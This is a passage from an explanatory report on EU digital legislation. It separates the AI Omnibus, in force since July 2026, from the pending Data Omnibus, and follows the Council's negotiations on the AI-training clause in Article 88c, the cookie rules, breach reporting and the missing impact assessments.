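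Talks resumed under Ireland's Council presidency, and Germany stopped another vote around the end of September. It wanted to exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR, an idea that even some of its allies did not support. Other states thought the draft already went too far. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real personal data to train AI. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to adding a rule for one technology to the GDPR, which had so far been technology-neutral.

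The Council adopted its mandate on Wednesday 21 October and announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026), though MediaLaws lists the position under 22 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Together, the three countries have about a fifth of the EU's population, too little to block a decision.

The Council's mandate departs from the Commission's proposal on several of its best-known points. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explained that the Council would keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data and replace the single EU entry point for incident reports with national ones. Cookie rules would stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with more exceptions to the consent requirement. Rudl added that the Council had rejected the plan to make websites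 follow choices set in a browser. An article from November 2025 that describes the Commission's changes is therefore out of date, because they are not law and the member states' governments no longer support them in the form proposed.

### The position in early December 2026

In October, Rudl and Ströbele Romero expected Parliament to have its position in February 2027, with trilogues to follow. That timetable became less certain on 7 December, when Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a dispute within the EPP. This dispute is separate from the one between Salla and Kaljurand, who belong to different groups.

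The only source for the pause is the confederation, which has an interest in the legislation and reported the pause alongside seven amendments that Nordic business organisations wanted. The pause is therefore less certain than the votes and dates above. Whether or not it happened, Parliament had no mandate, trilogues had not begun, and the existing GDPR and cookie rules applied.

| Step | AI Omnibus | Data Omnibus |
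|---|---|---|
| Lead committees | IMCO and LIBE | ITRE and LIBE |
| Rapporteurs | Arba Kokalari (EPP) and Michael McNamara (Renew Europe) | Aura Salla (EPP) and Marina Kaljurand (Socialists and Democrats) |
| Council mandate | 13 March 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| Parliament's mandate | 26 March 2026, by 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions | None yet; expected in February 2027 before the reported pause |
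| Trilogues | 26 March to 7 May 2026 | Not started |
| Committee vote on the deal | 2 June 2026, by 93 to 4 with 15 abstentions | None |
| Parliament's final vote | 16 June 2026, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions | None |
| Council adoption | 29 June 2026 | None |
| Publication | 24 July 2026 | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 27 July 2026 | Proposal awaiting Parliament's mandate |

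A committee's name alone does not show which bill a news report concerns. LIBE leads on both bills, and IMCO voted on both in 2026. IMCO approved the final deal on the AI Omnibus in June, then voted in November on advice to other committees about the Data Omnibus. ITRE is a more useful clue because it leads only on the Data Omnibus.

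## What the confusion does to legislative scrutiny

Anyone who thought there was only one bill may have stopped paying attention in July 2026, when the AI Omnibus became law, though the text of the Data Omnibus was still changing. One of the Data Omnibus's most disputed provisions was Article 88c, a proposed GDPR clause on using personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Because the clause concerns AI, it is easy to mistake it for part of the AI Omnibus. Between April and October, the member states' governments removed the clause from their draft and then put a version of it back.

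### The AI training clause after November 2025

In the Council, the country holding the presidency writes successive compromise texts to find one that enough governments will support. Cyprus, which held it in the first half of 2026, put Article 88c up for discussion in February. Its first compromise text left the AI provisions unresolved, as EDRi noted in March. In the second, dated 15 April, Cyprus rejected the clause. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, overstated the effect, because companies could still have relied on the GDPR's general rule on legitimate interest without Article 88c.

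The presidency explained the deletion in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June. It gave three main reasons:

- The safeguards in Article 88c mostly repeated duties already in the GDPR, and stating them twice could create doubt about which version counted.
- Several governments wanted the GDPR to stay neutral between technologies, and a special clause might prejudge how companies and authorities should weigh the interests in an individual case.
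- Singling out one legal basis could suggest that it ranked above the others, when the GDPR leaves each organisation to choose and justify its own.

The presidency moved the idea into Recital 33a instead. A recital is a paragraph in a law's preamble that helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights or duties of its own. Recital 33a would have said that developing and deploying AI "may be regarded" as a legitimate interest, subject to the rest of the GDPR.

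Supporters of the clause thought this was too weak. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, had argued for keeping Article 88c. In September, *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian digital industry association IVSZ, called restoring the article "the priority". The signatories warned that national authorities could interpret a recital in different ways.

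By then the Irish presidency had drafted a new version, numbered Article 88 bis. The Austrian privacy group noyb published the leaked text on 21 September and attacked it in *KI*. Its founder, Max Schrems, called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argued that companies would no longer have to weigh their interests against people's rights case by case, and that any weighing would almost always favour AI. It also published German proposals to restrict people's rights to be told how their data is used and to have errors corrected. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) carried Schrems's warning the same day.

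The Council included the new article in its October mandate, again with legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR as the legal basis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) says that AI companies often rely on that basis already, but that its use for training has been legally contested. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* adds that people would keep a right to object.

Article 6(1)(f) contains the balancing test, so a clause that relies on it does not openly abolish the test. The dispute is about the clause's effect in practice, because a regulator may find it harder to rule against an AI company when the law names AI as a legitimate interest. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) warned in July that a case-by-case test could turn into "a broad permission structure". Parliament can still change or reject the proposed article.

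By July, the Council's latest draft had dropped Article 88c, but governments had not agreed on that draft and Parliament had no position. A small AI developer that wanted the clause back and a patients' group that wanted it kept out both had good reason to write to their governments that summer. Either might have stayed silent if it had heard that "the Digital Omnibus" was law and assumed that Article 88c was already in force.

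Nobody appears to have documented a case in which the confusion caused someone to miss a chance to intervene. The groups that intervened publicly over Article 88c follow EU legislation professionally, and they knew which bill contained it and acted in time. People who rely on headlines are more likely to have missed an opportunity, but this would be hard to detect because there is no record of the letters they didn't write. A survey asking small firms and local associations what they thought had become law could test this.

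Readers can also make this mistake without mixing up the two bills. A reader of Agence Europe's headline in April could have known exactly which bill Article 88c belonged to and still concluded that it was finished. noyb's *AI*, a response to the October mandate, says in its summary that member states "passed a highly controversial change to the GDPR", when they had passed a negotiating position.

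### Cookie banners and compliance plans

The cookie rules changed in the same way after the first wave of coverage. Article 88b, for example, proposed a duty to obey choices set in a browser. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), dated 1 June, called this the only part of the proposal aimed at concrete simplification for users, and the presidency still wanted to keep it in revised form. Ten days later the presidency had deleted the article, after ambassadors discussed its technical difficulties and the lack of evidence about its effects.

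By June, the Council had added fraud prevention to its list of exemptions from consent. Rudl reported that the Council also plans to stop sites from repeating a cookie request for four months after a user accepts or refuses. The Commission had proposed six months after a refusal, while Germany thought three months was enough. A website owner who believed in July that the new rules were in force and removed a consent banner could have broken the existing ePrivacy rules.

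For companies, a mistake about reporting deadlines could be expensive. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Digital Omnibus would extend this to 96 hours and exempt less serious breaches. If a retailer discovers on Monday at 9 a.m. that someone has copied its customer list, current law gives it until Thursday at 9 a.m. to report the breach. But if its security manager has read that the Digital Omnibus is in force and has updated the response plan, the report may go out on Friday. For a less serious breach, the company might not send a report.

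Even if the Data Omnibus passes, that plan might not be correct straight away. Under the draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, the new deadline would not have applied until 18 months after the law entered into force.

The opposite error is also possible. A company that reads in December 2026 that the Digital Omnibus is stuck in Parliament may assume that none of it applies yet. But the AI Omnibus's bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material took effect on 2 December, and the AI Act's transparency rules have applied since August. Companies had access to clear advice: an article on the website of EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, had told readers to expect the August date and separated "the AI part of the Digital Omnibus" from the slower data part. As with Article 88c, there seems to be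 no public record of a company breaking the law because of this error.

### The evidence behind each bill

The Commission proposed both bills without an impact assessment, its formal study of a proposal's likely effects and the alternatives to it. It described the changes as targeted and, according to the Council's June draft mandate, stated that the Data Omnibus was not intended to weaken protections. EDRi objected that the changes went well beyond targeted amendments, and that the Commission had relied on selected "reality checks" and on meetings in which industry had far more of a voice than civil society.

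The defence is stronger for the AI Omnibus. Its main purpose was to move a date, and a full assessment could have taken much of the time left before August. The Data Omnibus had no such deadline, and it would change the definition of personal data, on which the whole GDPR depends. EU leaders called in March for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026, but missing that target has no legal consequence.

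Both bills rely on the same staff working document. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė cite its estimate that the two bills together would save at least €1 billion a year. Legislators cannot tell from that total whether a particular amendment is worthwhile. Their study for Parliament therefore recommended clearer evidence for each major amendment, including how much each type of organisation would save and who would gain or lose.

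The missing assessment influenced the negotiations on the Data Omnibus. Many governments in the Council raised it repeatedly, especially over changes to the GDPR. The presidency gave it as a reason for dropping the browser setting. EDRi accused the Council of caring about evidence only when a proposal helped people refuse tracking. That is partly fair, since the Council kept other changes that nobody had assessed either. But the presidency also said the missing assessment had made it harder to consider a new definition of personal data, and the Council kept the existing definition, as EDRi had wanted.

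The EU's data protection authorities issued a separate opinion on each bill: Joint Opinion 1/2026 on the AI Omnibus and Joint Opinion 2/2026 on the Data Omnibus. Both opinions come from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

On the AI bill, they asked for strict limits on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, a request that also appears in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides for professionals. They also advised against ending the registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. The final law follows both recommendations, although Parliament and the Council may have had other reasons for their changes.

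The data protection authorities' opinion on the Data Omnibus was mixed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported that they thought the new definition of personal data would go further than the EU Court of Justice's case law and might encourage companies to look for loopholes. They also wanted to delete the Commission's proposed power to set criteria for when coded data stops being personal. But they supported the longer deadline and higher threshold for reporting breaches, and common templates for organisations' privacy risk assessments. Agence Europe reported that they could accept Article 88c, on AI training, if it came with safeguards. The Council therefore took a stricter line on the clause in April than the authorities had.

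EDRi reported in July that Parliament had requested a substitute impact assessment for the Data Omnibus, apparently limited in scope and not mainly concerned with fundamental rights. It is unclear whether the study has been published. If members receive it before Parliament adopts its mandate, they can still use it to change the bill. A new study of the AI Omnibus could only inform a later amendment.

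### Why criticism should name the bill

On 17 March 2026, EDRi ended the introduction to an article on the Data Omnibus by advising legislators to "reject the Digital Omnibus entirely". The article made clear which bill it was about, but two parliamentary committees voted on their position on the AI Omnibus the next day, and a member who had seen only that sentence could have taken it as advice on that vote. By July, EDRi was describing the two bills under separate headings.

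Using the right name matters more now because critics of the two bills need to ask for different things. Parliament can still reject or rewrite the Data Omnibus, so its critics should take their objections to the ITRE and LIBE committees or to national governments. Only another law can change the AI Omnibus, but its critics can meanwhile try to influence the Commission's guidance and how authorities enforce the rules.

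Evidence also loses force when it is applied to the wrong bill. The data protection authorities' warning about the definition of personal data is not an argument against the AI Omnibus, which does not change that definition. A speaker who says that "the data protection authorities criticised the Omnibus" does not specify which opinion or provision is meant, or whether the provision still exists. Opponents can then dismiss the whole complaint by pointing to the mistake.

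### The case for examining the bills together

The bills are separate, but they affect many of the same companies and people, and some of their effects are visible only when the two are read together. The study by Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė covers both and has a chapter on where the EU's digital laws overlap. The Italian Senate (2026) sent the Council a submission filed under both bills and a third proposal.

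For the company that trains a model to rank job applicants, the AI Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules and allows the use of sensitive data to test for bias. The Council's version of the Data Omnibus would give the company an explicit basis for training on personal data. The Council's June draft also contained an exception for sensitive data left in the training set by accident. Each change has a reasonable argument behind it, but together they would give the company more freedom to use applicants' data, possibly before the stricter AI rules begin. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė similarly said that the two exceptions for sensitive data shift discretion to companies and make safeguards and supervision more important.

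Separate votes can hide this combined effect. When Parliament approved the delay to the high-risk rules on 16 June, the Council's draft of the Data Omnibus did not include Article 88c. Four months later the Council backed a new version that explicitly permitted AI training. Members who accepted the delay in June could not have known that governments would do this, though they might have voted the same way if they had known. The GDPR's other protections apply throughout.

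The covers of the Council of the EU's June draft mandate, June guidance note and *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) of 15 April all list Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, among the laws that the Data Omnibus would amend. This seems to be further evidence of overlap, but the titles of the legal texts inside the draft mandate and the April compromise do not mention the AI Act.

The presidency's note of 11 June, which goes through the compromise text article by article, describes no amendment to the AI Act either. The reference is probably a clerical error. The same covers also misnumber the GDPR as 2016/1679 instead of 2016/679.

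The October mandate, document ST 14756/26, probably does not amend the AI Act. The Council of the EU announced it as a position on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting, and Cornelißen does not include the AI Act among the laws it would change. Both sources are summaries, so they may omit a small technical amendment. The real overlap is between the GDPR clauses on AI and the AI Act's own rules, so the covers are weak evidence that the bills should be examined together.

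The better evidence, from the hiring example and the timing of the votes, supports studying the bills' combined effects and giving the committees on each bill the same information. It does not show that Parliament should have voted on them together. A joint vote would have delayed the AI Omnibus past the August deadline, because governments took until October to agree on the Data Omnibus. The evidence also does not justify reporting the two as one law, because a study of their combined effects has to start from the rules that already apply. Parliament's substitute assessment could still study those effects by treating the AI Omnibus as existing law and examining what the Data Omnibus would add.
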